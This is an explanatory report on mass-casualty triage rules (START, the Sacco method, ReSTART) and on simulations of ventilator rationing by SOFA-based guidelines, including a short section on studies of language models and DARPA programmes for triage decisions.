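A hospital that has opened beds, moved nurses and saved fluids may still have more patients than it can treat at once. A priority rule sets the order of treatment. Ambulance crews need one at the scene of a crash or a bombing, and emergency departments and operating rooms need one when the patients arrive.

### A fixed order

The most widely used rule in the United States is START (Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment). It dates from the 1980s and takes less than 60 seconds per patient, according to *A Qualitative Assessment of Studies Evaluating the Classification Accuracy of Personnel*. A responder makes four checks, in the order given in *A multi-national observational study on the concordance between the translational triage tool* and with the cut-offs in *Expert consensus on the evaluation and diagnosis of combat injuries*:

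1. Can the patient walk? If so, the patient is "minor" (green tag).
2. Is the patient breathing? If not, the patient is dead or "expectant", meaning expected to die (black). More than 30 breaths a minute makes the patient "immediate" (red).
3. Does colour return within 2 seconds after the responder presses on the skin? If not, the patient is immediate.
4. Can the patient follow a simple command? If not, the patient is immediate.

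Patients who can't walk but pass the other checks are "delayed" (yellow). Crews take all the immediate patients first, then the delayed ones, then the minor ones.

START both sorts patients and sets the order in which they are treated. Mills (2012), in *Patient Prioritization and Resource Allocation in Mass Casualty Incidents*, points out that researchers have mostly tried to improve the sorting. The order is the same whether there are two ambulances or twenty. This matters little with twenty, because the delayed patients won't wait long, but with two, crews can spend hours on people who will probably die while others who would have lived get worse in the queue.

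### When the best order flips

Suppose one surgical team treats one patient an hour. The table gives invented chances of survival for each hour in which treatment might happen.

| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate patient | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delayed patient | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Gap | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

With two immediate and two delayed patients, treating the immediate patients first saves 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 2.3 lives on average. Treating the delayed patients first saves 0.9 + 0.85 + 0.1 + 0 = 1.85, so START's order is right.

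With two more delayed patients, treating the immediate patients first saves 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 2.7 lives. Treating the delayed patients first saves 0.9 + 0.85 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 3.25 lives, but both immediate patients die. The best order has reversed, although no patient's condition has changed.

The bottom row of the table shows why. Treating a delayed patient instead of an immediate one in a given hour adds that hour's gap to the number of lives saved, so the best plan gives delayed patients the hours with the biggest gaps. Two delayed patients should get hours 3 and 4, and four should get hours 1 to 4. Three should get hours 2 to 4, which means treating one immediate patient, then all three delayed patients, then the other immediate patient. This order saves 2.85 lives, compared with 2.6 for immediate-first and 2.55 for delayed-first.

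The best order depends on the hospital's resources as well as on which patients are waiting. If a second team arrives at the start, the hospital can treat two patients an hour. With two immediate and four delayed patients, treating the immediate patients first now saves 4.3 lives, compared with 3.7 if the delayed patients go first, so START's order is again the better one.

To choose the order, software has to know how many patients of each kind are waiting, how fast teams can treat them, and both survival curves. In a disaster all of these are uncertain. Suppose that delayed patients really hold out an hour longer than the software assumes, so that their chance in hour 5 is 0.7 instead of 0.3, and in hour 6 it is 0.3 instead of 0.1. For two immediate and four delayed patients, the results are:

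| Order | Lives saved, original curve | Lives saved, decline an hour later |
|---|---|---|
| Both immediate patients first | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| All delayed patients first | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| One immediate, four delayed, one immediate | 3.15 | 3.55 |

An error of one hour puts immediate-first slightly ahead of delayed-first again. The mixed order is the safest choice. Compared with delayed-first, it saves 0.1 fewer lives if the original curve is right and 0.3 more if the decline comes later. A program that reports only the best order for one curve would omit this option.

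### The Sacco method

The Sacco Triage Method, conceived shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, replaces START's categories with a calculation. *Application of a New Resource-Constrained Triage Method to Military-Age Victims* (Navin, Sacco and McGill, 2009) explains how it works.

Each patient gets 0 to 4 points for breathing rate, for pulse and for the best movement in response to a command or pain. Someone who takes 28 breaths a minute (3 points), has a pulse of 130 (3 points) and obeys commands (4 points) scores 10 out of 12. For gunshot wounds, the formula for the chance of survival is:

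P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(4.70 − 0.70 × score))

This is about 71% for a score of 8, 54% for a score of 7 and 13% for a score of 4, based on the records of Pennsylvania trauma centres.

The method also requires estimates of how fast patients get worse while they wait, and there were too few data on that. So 11 trauma experts gave anonymous estimates, read each other's reasons and estimated again. They expected a gunshot patient with a score of 8 to stay at 8 for an hour, but one with a score of 7 to drop to 4. After that hour, the first patient would have a 71% chance of survival and the second a 13% chance.

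The software then chooses V(s,t), the number of patients with starting score s to move in period t, to make this total as large as possible:

expected survivors = Σ P(s,t) × V(s,t)

Here P(s,t) is the chance of survival for a patient with starting score s who leaves in period t. The plan can't move more patients in a period than the vehicles can carry, or more patients with a given score than there are. Standard software solves the problem in seconds and can solve it again when another ambulance arrives. For crews without a computer, Navin and colleagues worked out rules in advance. If the journey takes 90 minutes, gunshot patients with scores of 7, 6 and 5 have priority in the first half hour. By the third half hour, those with scores of 9 and 8 have priority.

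Navin and colleagues compared the method with START in 18 simulations of 60 patients each. The table shows the expected number of survivors among gunshot patients at the scene, half of them classed as immediate and half as delayed. The START figure is a range because START doesn't specify an order within the immediate group.

| Patients moved per half hour | START | Sacco method |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10.5 to 12.2 | 17.0 |
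| 10 | 5.2 to 7.9 | 13.9 |
| 6 | 0.8 to 4.3 | 11.2 |

(The paper's text describes these rows as different mixes of patients, but its figures for the maximum possible survivors only fit if the transport rate is what changes.)

The advantage grows as transport gets scarcer, as in the worked example. But the simulations count survivors using the same curves that the software used to make its plan, and on those curves no other order can produce more survivors. The simulations therefore show how much the order would matter if the experts were right about how patients deteriorate, but don't test whether they were.

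The method has had some use outside simulations. HMP Global Learning Network reports a large military trial at Camp Pendleton and a first rollout in Okaloosa County, Florida, but gives no count of lives saved in a disaster.

Mills lists objections to the method. Crews would have to learn a new score and send data from a chaotic scene. After one bridge collapse, reviewers concluded that the method would not have helped, because nobody would have entered data before the patients left. The sequences it produces are also hard to explain. In one published example, the best sequence of scores was 6, 8, 7, 4, 3, 4, 2, 3. According to a 2010 review that Mills cites, the company that sells the method had funded and written every published article on it.

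### Keeping START's categories and changing the order

Mills, Nilay Argon and Serhan Ziya proposed a simpler alternative, ReSTART (Resource-based START), in *Resource-Based Patient Prioritization in Mass-Casualty Incidents*. Crews sort patients as before, and only the order of the immediate and delayed groups can change.

The model assumes that the gap between the two survival curves rises to a single peak and then falls, as it does in the worked example. Mills proves that the delayed patients should then go in one unbroken block. Crews start with immediate patients, switch to the delayed ones at a certain time, and finally return to any immediate patients who are left. The exact switching time takes a computer search, but a good approximation needs only arithmetic:

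switching time = m − ½ × D × r ÷ K

Here m is the time at which the gap peaks, D is the number of delayed patients, r is an ambulance's round-trip time and K is the number of ambulances. If the switching time is zero or less, delayed patients go first from the start. If all the immediate patients have left before the switching time, the order is the same as START's.

Suppose the gap peaks at 35 minutes, a round trip takes 30 minutes, and 10 delayed patients are waiting. With 5 ambulances, crews should switch to the delayed patients after 35 − 30 = 5 minutes. With 10 ambulances, they should switch after 35 − 15 = 20 minutes. With 20 delayed patients and 5 ambulances, the result is negative (35 − 60 = −25), so crews should take the delayed patients first.

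An even simpler version keeps the same order throughout. It puts immediate patients first if the total of immediate and delayed patients is no more than 2 × K × m ÷ r, and delayed patients first otherwise. In this example the limit is 11 patients with 5 ambulances and 23 with 10. The advantage of this version is that crews can count the seriously injured before they finish sorting them into these two groups.

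Mills compared ReSTART with START on 7,500 simulated incidents with 50 patients each, using five sets of survival curves. With 5 ambulances, ReSTART reduced the death rate among immediate and delayed patients by an average of 0.7% to 6.8%, depending on the curves. With 15 ambulances, the average reduction was at most 1.2%.

The simulations also included several kinds of error:

- Wrong curves. When Mills changed each number behind the curves at random by up to 10%, the switching rule did significantly worse than START in only 2 of the 7,500 incidents. With changes of up to 20%, it did worse in 82. For the simpler version the figures were 203 and 281, because a small error in m can reverse the whole order.
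- Wrong categories. Mills had crews label 60% of delayed patients as immediate and 5% of immediate patients as delayed, then correct the labels after 40 minutes. The largest average reduction fell only from 6.8% to 6.0%.
- Late patients. If 80% of patients weren't ready to leave at the start, the largest average reduction was 5.7%.

This is reassuring about random errors. But the curves come from the Sacco method's estimates for gunshot wounds, including those of its 11 experts. A single emergency physician estimated how the Sacco scores match START's categories. So the two methods don't support each other independently. If the experts misjudged how quickly delayed patients decline, as in the one-hour example, both methods will tend to make the same mistake. Burns or crush injuries might need quite different curves. Mills, Argon and colleagues (2014), in *ReSTART*, call for further validation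 before anyone uses the method in the field.

### Turning a policy into code

Programming even a fixed rule means deliberately filling gaps that a person applying it would fill without noticing. The best record of this is *Simulating crisis triage* (Walsh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which coded eight ways of allocating ventilators, including a lottery and first come, first served. Most of them rank patients by SOFA score, but any priority rule leaves the same gaps.

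Triage thresholds need to be exact and cover every value. START is supposed to be exact, but versions of it differ. A patient taking exactly 30 breaths a minute passes the check described above but fails the one in *Comparison between simple triage and rapid treatment and Taiwan Triage and Acuity*, which applied START to the records of earthquake victims and required fewer than 30. That study also replaced "follows commands" with a score above 13 on the Glasgow Coma Scale. A drowsy, confused patient who obeys commands can score 13, and so would move from delayed to immediate. Walsh and colleagues describe one Canadian age group as under 40 and the next as 41 to 60, which leaves out anyone who is exactly 40, although their comparison table gives the second group as 40 to 60. A doctor would hardly notice the gap, but software might leave a 40-year-old patient off the list.

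Triage software also needs a rule for missing data. Besides scoring missing parts of SOFA as normal, Walsh and colleagues used the next day's score for patients who had none on the day they first needed a ventilator. This is reasonable in a study of old records, but the next day's score isn't available in a live emergency, so a programmer who reused their code would need a different rule for these patients.

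Ties are common when a policy has only a few priority groups. The Maryland policy breaks them by age group, with everyone under 50 ahead of those aged 50 to 70, so a 45-year-old has priority over a 55-year-old. The Pennsylvania policy puts both in its 40 to 60 group, and the computer picks one at random. New York's policy uses a random draw regardless of age. The software should record each random draw so that nobody can run it again until a preferred patient wins.

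Reassessment times can matter as much as the scores. In several of the policies, patients who already have a ventilator and aren't yet due for reassessment have priority over everyone else, so a three-day interval protects them for longer than a two-day one. Maryland's policy gave no schedule after day 5, so Walsh and colleagues chose to reassess every two days. They also ran most of the policies once a day at 10 a.m., so a ventilator that became free at 11 p.m. stayed unused until morning. This delay is harmless in a simulation, but a hospital shouldn't use the same once-a-day schedule.

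The hardest parts to code are the vague ones. Walsh and colleagues turned "severe trauma" into a predicted death rate of at least 90%, and "evidence of frailty" into a score of 6 or more on a frailty scale. They marked other clauses "Unable to operationalize", including:

- metastatic cancer with an expected survival of a year or less despite treatment (University of California)
- advanced and irreversible immunocompromise (Saskatchewan)
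- "any other conditions resulting in immediate or near immediate mortality" (New York).

Leaving such a clause out also changes the policy. New York's catch-all would send some dying patients to the back of the queue, but without it they are ranked by their scores like everyone else. It would be better for the software to stop at a vague clause, ask a clinician, and record the answer. Walsh and colleagues did something similar by reading charts by hand, but a hospital may not have time for that during a surge.

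### Language models and robots

A language model can answer even when a clause is vague, which makes it both useful and risky. In 2023, *ChatGPT's performance before and after teaching in mass casualty incident triage* found that ChatGPT put 26.7% of written cases in the right START category and rated 66.7% as more urgent than they were. After the researchers taught it START, it got 80% right, compared with 64.3% for medical students on the same questions. These percentages are consistent with a test of only 15 cases, and the model is long out of date. Ordinary code can apply START's four checks without error once someone has entered the measurements, so the test is no reason to use a language model to apply them.

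Researchers have more recently studied whether a model can follow a particular person's values when experts disagree. Much of the interest comes from DARPA, the US military's research agency. DARPA (2022) planned its In the Moment programme to last three and a half years, starting with two years on triage in small military units. Turek (2024), in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, describes the goal as algorithms that share the decision-making attributes of trusted humans, and a numerical "alignment score" for how well they match.

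Researchers test this with multiple-choice scenarios. In one from *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024), six wounded soldiers arrive at a field hospital, and the medic can treat three and must leave the others to an inexperienced helper. The researchers compared language models' usual answers with their answers when told to favour an attribute such as high risk aversion. *DecisionFlow* (2025) uses high and low versions of six attributes, including fairness, risk aversion and sticking to protocol.

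*ALIGN* (2025) gives an example in which a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief are both hurt, and the thief's injuries are worse. With no special instruction, the model selects the thief for treatment first because of the injuries. With the setting "high moral desert", it selects the other person first, on the grounds that this person has more "moral merit". The two cases differ only by a line in the instructions. A hospital that used such a model would have to control who can edit that line as carefully as it controls its triage policy.

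In these tests, a model scores high when its answers match the target attribute, so a model told to be unfair scores high for unfair answers. The scores therefore measure how closely a model follows the values it is given, and they don't predict how many patients would live.

The programme's results on trust have a similar limit. McVay, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, reports that alignment predicts trust, and suggests using the software as an emergency back-up. But people may trust a program because it agrees with them, even when they are wrong, which makes automation bias more likely. In an announcement, DARPA (2023) reported that Turek expected the programme to support both fully automated decisions and semi-automated ones that people could override.

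There is less evidence on large disasters than DARPA originally planned to gather. ExecutiveGov reported that work on mass-casualty events would follow the small-unit phase. Kitware, one of the companies involved, reports in *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) that the second phase moved to cybersecurity instead.

DARPA's other project, the Triage Challenge, aims to improve how casualties are found and examined. Medics now examine everyone by hand. DARPA (2026) wants sensors to identify who needs a medic first, and expects this to be faster, less subjective and easier to scale up. In the November 2026 final, RoboScout, a University of Maryland team, won $1.5 million with drones and four-legged Spot robots (Violante, 2026, *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot*). The win doesn't show how often the robots would miss a dying patient in a real disaster. Still,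 using sensors to find and assess casualties may be the more useful direction for adaptive triage, because ReSTART and the Sacco method both depend on an early and accurate count.

### A fixed rule or one that adapts

START is fast and needs no count, forecast or network connection. American training manuals already teach it, so crews from different counties can work together. A paramedic can also explain it to a patient's family in a sentence. It also predicts death fairly well. *Management of mass casualty incidents* cites a study of 530,695 trauma patients in which START scored 0.846 for predicting death, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. However, those patients had everyday injuries, and the score measures how well START sorts patients, not whether treating them in that order is best.

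A fixed treatment order can be badly wrong when help is scarcest, which is a good reason to adapt it. But in Mills's simulations, changing the order hardly mattered when there were plenty of ambulances, so START's fixed order does little harm in most emergencies. Adapting helps mainly in the worst incidents, when the patient counts are also least reliable.

Staff may also find it very hard to follow an adaptive rule. Under delayed-first, they have to walk past a dying patient who might be saved to treat one who looks able to wait. Crews who don't trust the rule will probably follow it for some patients and ignore it for others, which could be worse than applying either order consistently.

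The most practical arrangement is probably to keep START's tags and usual order, and to have software track the number of patients, ambulances and surgical teams. If the queue passes a limit like the one in ReSTART's simplest version, the software can alert the person in charge and show how many lives each order is expected to save under several survival curves. That person should switch only if delayed-first or a mixed order is expected to save more lives under most of the curves. The software should repeat the comparison whenever another team arrives, since one extra team was enough to make immediate-first the best order again in the worked example.

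## Rationing ventilators: what the simulations found

A patient who can't breathe unaided won't survive a wait of several days for a ventilator, so a priority rule can determine who gets treated at all. Hospitals can ration ventilators at first allocation, by withholding one from a new patient so that another can have it. They can also ration them later by reallocation, which means taking a ventilator from a patient who isn't improving and giving it to someone else.

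The University of Pittsburgh's *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources during a Public Health Emergency* (2021), a model policy for hospitals, allows rationing only when efforts to expand intensive care and transfer patients have failed. Walsh and colleagues know of one case of ventilator rationing in New York City in the spring of 2020.

Nearly all the evidence about these rules therefore comes from simulations. Researchers take the records of patients who all got a ventilator, suppose there were fewer ventilators, and apply a rule. They know who survived, so they can count the survivors who would not have gotten a ventilator under the rule. They generally assume that anyone without a ventilator dies.

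### The score behind most of the rules

Most American rules rank patients by their SOFA score, which gives 0 to 4 points each to the brain, lungs, circulation, blood, liver and kidneys. Someone with badly failing lungs (3 points), low blood pressure (1) and weakened kidneys (2) scores 6 out of 24. Patients with low scores go first, on the assumption that they are more likely to survive.

Software can calculate SOFA scores about as accurately as senior intensive care doctors, according to the 2026 study *Automated Calculation of Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score*. *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19* reports that during the pandemic, the records system of the Yale New Haven hospitals calculated a score for every inpatient and recorded it every four hours. The hospitals had approved a rationing protocol but never activated it, so the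 score never decided anyone's treatment.

A correctly calculated SOFA score can still predict survival poorly. Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues (2025) note in *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care* that doctors designed SOFA to monitor intensive care patients with sepsis, not to predict who would survive. The score also depends on which measurements are used. In *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators*, Wunsch, Hill and colleagues (2020) scored patients by their first readings in intensive care and then by their worst readings in the first 24 hours. The score changed for 60% of patients, and for 18.6% it changed by at least 2 points, which is enough to move many people across a cut-off.

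### New York's guideline, step by step

New York State's guideline of 2015 is the rule that researchers have simulated most thoroughly. It has three steps:

1. Exclusion. Some conditions cause death almost immediately even with full treatment, such as a cardiac arrest that nobody witnessed or a brain injury that leaves no movement in response to pain. These patients get a ventilator only if there is one to spare.
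2. First allocation. Everyone else gets a colour based on their SOFA score. Red has the highest priority, then yellow, then blue.
3. Time trials. A patient who gets a ventilator keeps it for a set period. Staff then score the patient again and assign a new colour, which depends on both the score and its trend.

The table shows the cut-offs as Walsh and colleagues coded them. The original guideline has no colour for a score of exactly 7, and they chose red.

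| SOFA score | Red | Yellow | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 7 or less | 8–11 | over 11 |
| Day 2 | 11 or less and falling | 7 or less, unchanged | over 11, or 8–11 and unchanged, or rising |
| Day 5 | 7 or less, down by at least 3 | 7 or less, down by less than 3 | over 7, or unchanged, or rising |
| Every 2 days after that | nobody | 7 or less and falling | over 7, or unchanged, or rising |

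Each day, ventilators go first to patients partway through a time trial, then to red, yellow and blue patients in that order. According to *Clinical and Ethical Considerations in Allocation of Ventilators in an Influenza Pandemic*, the guideline breaks ties within a colour by random draw because no clinical evidence remains to distinguish these patients. The guideline rules out first come, first served because that would penalise disadvantaged people, who may find it harder to reach a hospital.

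The later rows are much stricter than the first. A patient whose score stays at 6 is red at the start, yellow on day 2 and blue on day 5. A new patient with a score of 11 is yellow and can take the machine, even though the new patient's organs are in much worse condition.

### The guideline applied to real patients

Walsh and colleagues (2023) applied the guideline to 674 patients who were on ventilators in a New York hospital group during the worst of the first Covid-19 wave. They simulated the 15-day crisis 10,000 times because the results depended on the random draws.

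On average, 163.9 patients, or 24.3%, lost a ventilator or never got one. Only about 10 of them, or one in seventeen, were turned down at the first allocation. The other 154 or so lost their ventilator after a time trial. Much of the research on these rules tests only the first allocation.

Of the patients who went without a ventilator in the simulation, 44.4% had survived in reality, compared with 34.8% of the newly arrived patients who received the reallocated machines. About 71 patients who would have lived lost their ventilators, while about 53 of those who received the machines lived.

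The difference just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = .06). If the two groups really had equal chances, a gap at least this large would turn up about 6% of the time. But the guideline is meant to save the most lives, so the recipients should have had the better chance, and the data show no sign that they did.

Patients' starting colours predicted survival somewhat. Of those who began as red, 40.2% survived, compared with 31.1% for yellow and 22.5% for blue, though only the difference between red and blue was statistically clear. Most of the problems arose later. Of the patients who went without a ventilator in the simulations, 45.5% had already been on one for at least a week and either scored 8 to 11 or scored below 7 without improving. In reality, 60.6% of these patients survived, a higher rate than among those who started as red. The guideline had put them in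 blue along with people whose organs were failing, and then drawn at random from the whole group.

According to a later paper by Walsh and colleagues, the simulated crisis began at 71.8% of the real peak, so the group must have had nearly 350 people on ventilators at that peak.

### What missing scores did

About half of the daily SOFA scores lacked one of their six parts, most often the brain or liver score. Doctors can't easily test the responses of a patient on paralysing drugs, and 41.8% of these patients received such drugs during the crisis.

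Walsh and colleagues counted missing parts as normal, which blurred the difference between the colours at the first allocation. When they left out patients with three or more parts missing, those who started as red survived clearly more often than those who started as yellow (P = .002). Survival still didn't differ clearly between yellow and blue.

A missing part of the score can also create a false trend when ventilators are reallocated. Suppose a patient's liver would score 2 every day, but nobody tests it on day 1. The total score is 6 on day 1 and 8 on day 2, when the test comes back. The patient seems to be getting worse and is reclassified as blue, although their condition hasn't changed. If the test is missing on day 2 instead, the same patient seems to improve and keeps the ventilator.

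Walsh and colleagues don't think this distorted their reallocation results much, partly because only 47.3% of the rationed patients were chosen for a worsening score. That is still a large share of patients, and one missing blood test can reverse the comparison used to choose them. Software should at least compare only the parts of the score that staff measured on both days.

### The revised guideline

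Walsh and colleagues also tested a small change, splitting the blue group by current SOFA score so that patients who score over 11 after a time trial lose their ventilators first and those with low scores lose them last.

With this change, 25.3% of the rationed patients had survived in reality, compared with 44.4% under the original guideline. The number of rationed patients rose from about 164 to 188, because some patients who had kept their ventilators under the original guideline, but soon died and freed them anyway, lost them earlier under the revised one. Even so, the number of would-be survivors who went without a ventilator fell from about 73 to about 47.

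This is a large gain for one extra sorting step that software could easily do. However, the researchers tested the revised guideline on the same patients whose data had exposed the flaw in the original, so it needs a test at another hospital, preferably with a different disease.

### Eight strategies on one platform

The 2026 paper by Walsh and colleagues extends the method to all 2,365 patients the hospital group had on ventilators that spring. The researchers compare New York's guideline and its revision with six other strategies, including a lottery and first come, first served, and run each one 10,000 times. They also test their harshest assumption by letting 10% or 30% of the would-be survivors live after losing a ventilator.

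The paper describes the methods and leaves the survival results for a separate publication. The result for first come, first served will probably matter most, because under that strategy nobody loses a ventilator. The 2023 study compared patients who lost ventilators with those who received them, but it didn't show how many people would have died if the hospitals had never reallocated ventilators.

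### Two guidelines that pick different patients

Two reasonable-looking rules can give lowest priority to mostly different patients. Wunsch and colleagues applied New York's guideline and a rule by the researchers White and Lo to 40,439 intensive care admissions at 208 American hospitals in 2014 and 2015. New York's guideline put 8.9% of the admissions in its lowest-priority group, and White and Lo's rule put 4.3% in its lowest group. Only 655 admissions (1.6%) were in the lowest group under both rules, about 14% of the 4,695 that at least one rule placed there.

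The main reason is long-term illness. White and Lo's original rule gives 1 to 4 points for the SOFA score, adds 2 or 4 points for serious existing conditions, and puts patients with 6 or more points last. Here is how the two rules treat two invented patients:

| Patient | New York | White and Lo |
|---|---|---|
| SOFA score 13, previously healthy | Lowest priority | 4 points, middle priority |
| SOFA score 7, severe chronic illness | Highest priority | 2 + 4 = 6 points, lowest priority |

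New York's guideline is based only on whether a patient will survive the present illness, while White and Lo also give weight to how long the patient is likely to live afterwards. The disagreement is partly about values, so better data wouldn't remove it. A hospital that builds one of these rules into its software is also choosing between those values, even if no one discusses it.

Neither rule identified patients who were beyond help. Of the patients placed in the lowest-priority group, 38.6% under New York's guideline and 56.2% under White and Lo's survived to leave hospital.

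In the same data, New York's guideline becomes stricter over time. Of the patients who were still in intensive care and not already in the lowest priority group, it moved 4.7% into that group after two days and 28.3% after five. These were ordinary patients treated before the pandemic, so the later cut-offs are not severe only for people with Covid-19.

### Lives, life-years and age

In *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care*, Herington, Shand and colleagues (2024) tested whether saving the most lives conflicts with saving the most years of life, as planners often assume. They used data from 3,707 admissions of patients who needed ventilators at three hospitals around Rochester, New York. In their main simulation, they paired the patients at random and gave each pair one ventilator. A rule chose who got it, and the other patient died. They repeated this 1,000 times.

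The table shows how many more lives and life-years each rule saved than a lottery, per 1,000 patients. The last three columns show lives saved per 1,000 patients in each group.

| Rule | Lives | Life-years | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youngest first, in ten-year bands | 29.1 | 3,419 | 4.4 | 101.6 | 144.2 |
| Colorado (SOFA, other illnesses and age) | 26.3 | 2,681 | 7.7 | 86.0 | 109.2 |
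| Exact SOFA score | 16.6 | 842 | 12.4 | 41.1 | 44.8 |
| New York (SOFA in three bands) | 13.1 | 409 | 13.5 | 16.1 | 11.0 |
| Maryland (SOFA and other illnesses) | 8.5 | 423 | 8.1 | 13.6 | 13.6 |

The expected conflict didn't appear. Putting younger patients first saved the most lives and also the most life-years.

New York's guideline did poorly partly because its colour bands are so wide. In this group, 86% of patients had a SOFA score of 7 or less, so two patients picked at random had the same colour about three times out of four, and a lottery decided between them. Using the exact score breaks most of those ties, but it also means letting someone die over a one-point difference.

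These gains are small next to the harm from the shortage. With a machine for everyone, 72.6% of the patients survived. With half as many machines, allocated by lottery, 36.3% survived, which is 363 more deaths per 1,000 patients. The best rule prevented 29 of those deaths. When there were nine machines for every ten patients, the best rule saved only about 5 more lives per 1,000 patients than a lottery, and 2.9 more than New York's guideline. Finding more ventilators, or moving patients to hospitals that have them, saves far more lives than refining the rule.

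Herington and colleagues simulated only the initial allocation of ventilators, so their ranking doesn't account for reallocation. In the study by Walsh and colleagues, most of the rationing under New York's guideline happened through reallocation.

Hermsen and colleagues also found that age matters, using records of 7,660 patients on life support at 22 Midwestern hospitals. They built a score from 12 of the hospitals and tested it on the other ten:

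score = SOFA + 0.26 × (age − 18)

Each decade of age counts as much as 2.6 SOFA points. A 30-year-old with a SOFA score of 9 gets 12.1, and a 70-year-old with a SOFA score of 4 gets 17.5, so the younger patient gets priority, whereas the older one would under New York's guideline.

The new score reached 0.62 at the test hospitals, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. SOFA alone reached 0.54, and New York's three bands reached 0.51. SOFA alone predicted that 13% of patients under 40 and 14% of those over 80 would die. The actual figures were 5% and 31%.

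Adding age is thus the easiest way to improve these forecasts, but 0.62 is still weak, and many American states have removed age from their rules because of discrimination law.

### Why studies disagree about race

Critics fear that scores like these disadvantage Black patients, because people with worse access to health care often have more chronic illness. *Assessment of Disparities Associated With a Crisis Standards of Care Resource Allocation* (Gershengorn, Holt and colleagues, 2021) looked for this in 1,127 patients at two Miami hospitals, using a rule that combined SOFA with other illnesses. After adjustment for factors such as age and insurance, Black and White patients had the same priority scores on average (a ratio of 1.00, with a plausible range of 0.89 to 1.12). Hispanic patients' scores didn't differ from other patients' either. Counting other illnesses moved 16% of Black patients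 and 16% of White patients to a lower priority group.

The researchers suggest that their rule's design may have helped. It uses broad SOFA bands and counts only a patient's most serious condition, so someone with five illnesses gets no more points than someone with only the worst of them. They also studied only people who had reached hospital, and only illnesses that appeared in the records.

Hermsen and colleagues tested whether the same SOFA score meant the same chance of survival for White and Black patients, not just whether the two groups got similar scores. At their test hospitals, SOFA predicted death rates of 13.7% for White patients and 13.6% for Black patients, but the actual rates were 14.5% and 12.0%. A study that compared only the scores would have found no disparity. Because Black patients were more likely to survive than SOFA predicted, a rule based on it would give them fewer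 ventilators than it should if the aim is to save the most lives.

Creatinine, the blood measurement used for the kidney part of the score, may be part of the reason, since earlier research links it to the overestimate. Age is another part, because Black patients tend to become critically ill younger. Adding age lowered the prediction for Black patients only from 13.6% to 13.4% at the test hospitals, but it closed about a third of the gap at the hospitals where the researchers built the score.

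In Rochester, the rules that saved the most lives favoured Black and Hispanic patients, as the table above shows. These patients were younger on average (56 and 53, compared with 64 for White patients) and had slightly lower SOFA scores. Herington and colleagues suspect that this partly reflects who went to their hospitals, because a second large hospital system serves the same area. Bhavani and colleagues had found the opposite in an earlier simulation that covered only Covid-19 patients. A hospital therefore can't assume that a rule found fair elsewhere will be fair for its own patients.

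The Rochester results also make it harder to define fairness. New York's guideline gave the three groups the most equal gains. Switching to youngest-first would save about 86 more Black patients, 133 more Hispanic patients and about 9 fewer White patients per 1,000 in each group. Herington and colleagues call choosing New York's guideline in such a case "levelling down", because it achieves equality mainly by giving up large gains for some groups. However, the loss among White patients isn't trivial, since they made up 74% of admissions.

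### Scores learned from hospital records

If SOFA predicts so badly, software could instead learn a better score from past patients. The University of Colorado's hospital group did this in 2020. Bennett, a doctor on the project, recalls in CU Anschutz's *CU Data Scientists Partnered With UCHealth* that nobody had tested whether the existing predictors would meet the hospitals' needs, and that they turned out not to.

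TechTarget's *Developing a COVID-19 Mortality Risk Tool for EHR Integration* describes a team that started with SOFA and added other predictors, including some specific to Covid-19. Within a month, the team had a working system that calculated a risk of death every 15 minutes for every inpatient at 12 hospitals. This shows that hospitals can build a live rationing score quickly.

In a test on 27,296 hospital stays, the new score reached 0.94 for predicting death, compared with 0.90 for SOFA. For Covid-19 patients the figures were 0.90 and 0.85. These results aren't directly comparable with the much lower 0.54 and 0.62 that Hermsen and colleagues found, because most of the Colorado patients weren't critically ill and only 5.4% of the stays involved a ventilator. It is fairly easy to distinguish between someone recovering from an operation and someone with failing organs. A rationing score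 has to rank people who all need a ventilator, so a hospital should test it on those patients alone.

A learned score can also reflect past treatment decisions. Some patients die because they or their families chose to stop treatment, and hospital data often don't separate these deaths from the rest. If doctors in the past stopped treating patients with a certain condition early, the software will learn that the condition is deadly. Using the score to ration ventilators would then repeat those decisions and produce more data that seem to confirm them.

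More accurate predictions would also leave open the question of what the rule should aim for. The Oregon Health Authority convened an advisory committee on this question from May 2022 to June 2023. Its members most often favoured ranking patients by their chance of surviving to leave hospital, which is what a learned score estimates. But they agreed that every approach involves value judgements, even one based only on medical data.

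### The 2026 guideline

In March 2026 the Society of Critical Care Medicine, an organisation of intensive care professionals, published *Guidelines for the Allocation of Critical Care Resources to Adults* (Nates, Sicoutris and Jayaprakash, 2026), which it tried to base on evidence instead of expert opinion. The 21-person panel included doctors, nurses, ethicists, lawyers and representatives of patients and families. It made one recommendation and issued five statements saying it had too little evidence to make a recommendation.

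The panel conditionally recommends involving palliative care specialists early for patients at high risk of dying, which may shorten hospital stays. It rated the certainty of the evidence as very low. The recommendation doesn't help determine who should get a ventilator.

The panel took no position on whether to use a formal triage tool such as SOFA, or on whether to prefer clinicians' judgement to first come, first served. The other three statements cover transferring patients to another hospital, setting aside areas outside intensive care, and who should look after the patients there.

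*SCCM Guidelines for Allocation of Critical Care Resources*, a summary in the trade press, gives the reasons. Existing studies of triage tools mostly measured how well the tools predict death, not what happens when hospitals use them to choose patients. No study directly compared clinicians' judgement with first come, first served. The panel's search for evidence ended in November 2023, so it missed the work of Herington and Hermsen, but these further simulations and prediction tests probably wouldn't have changed the outcome. Hospitals can't cite this guideline for or against automating SOFA-based rationing.

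### Lottery, most lives, or keep what you have

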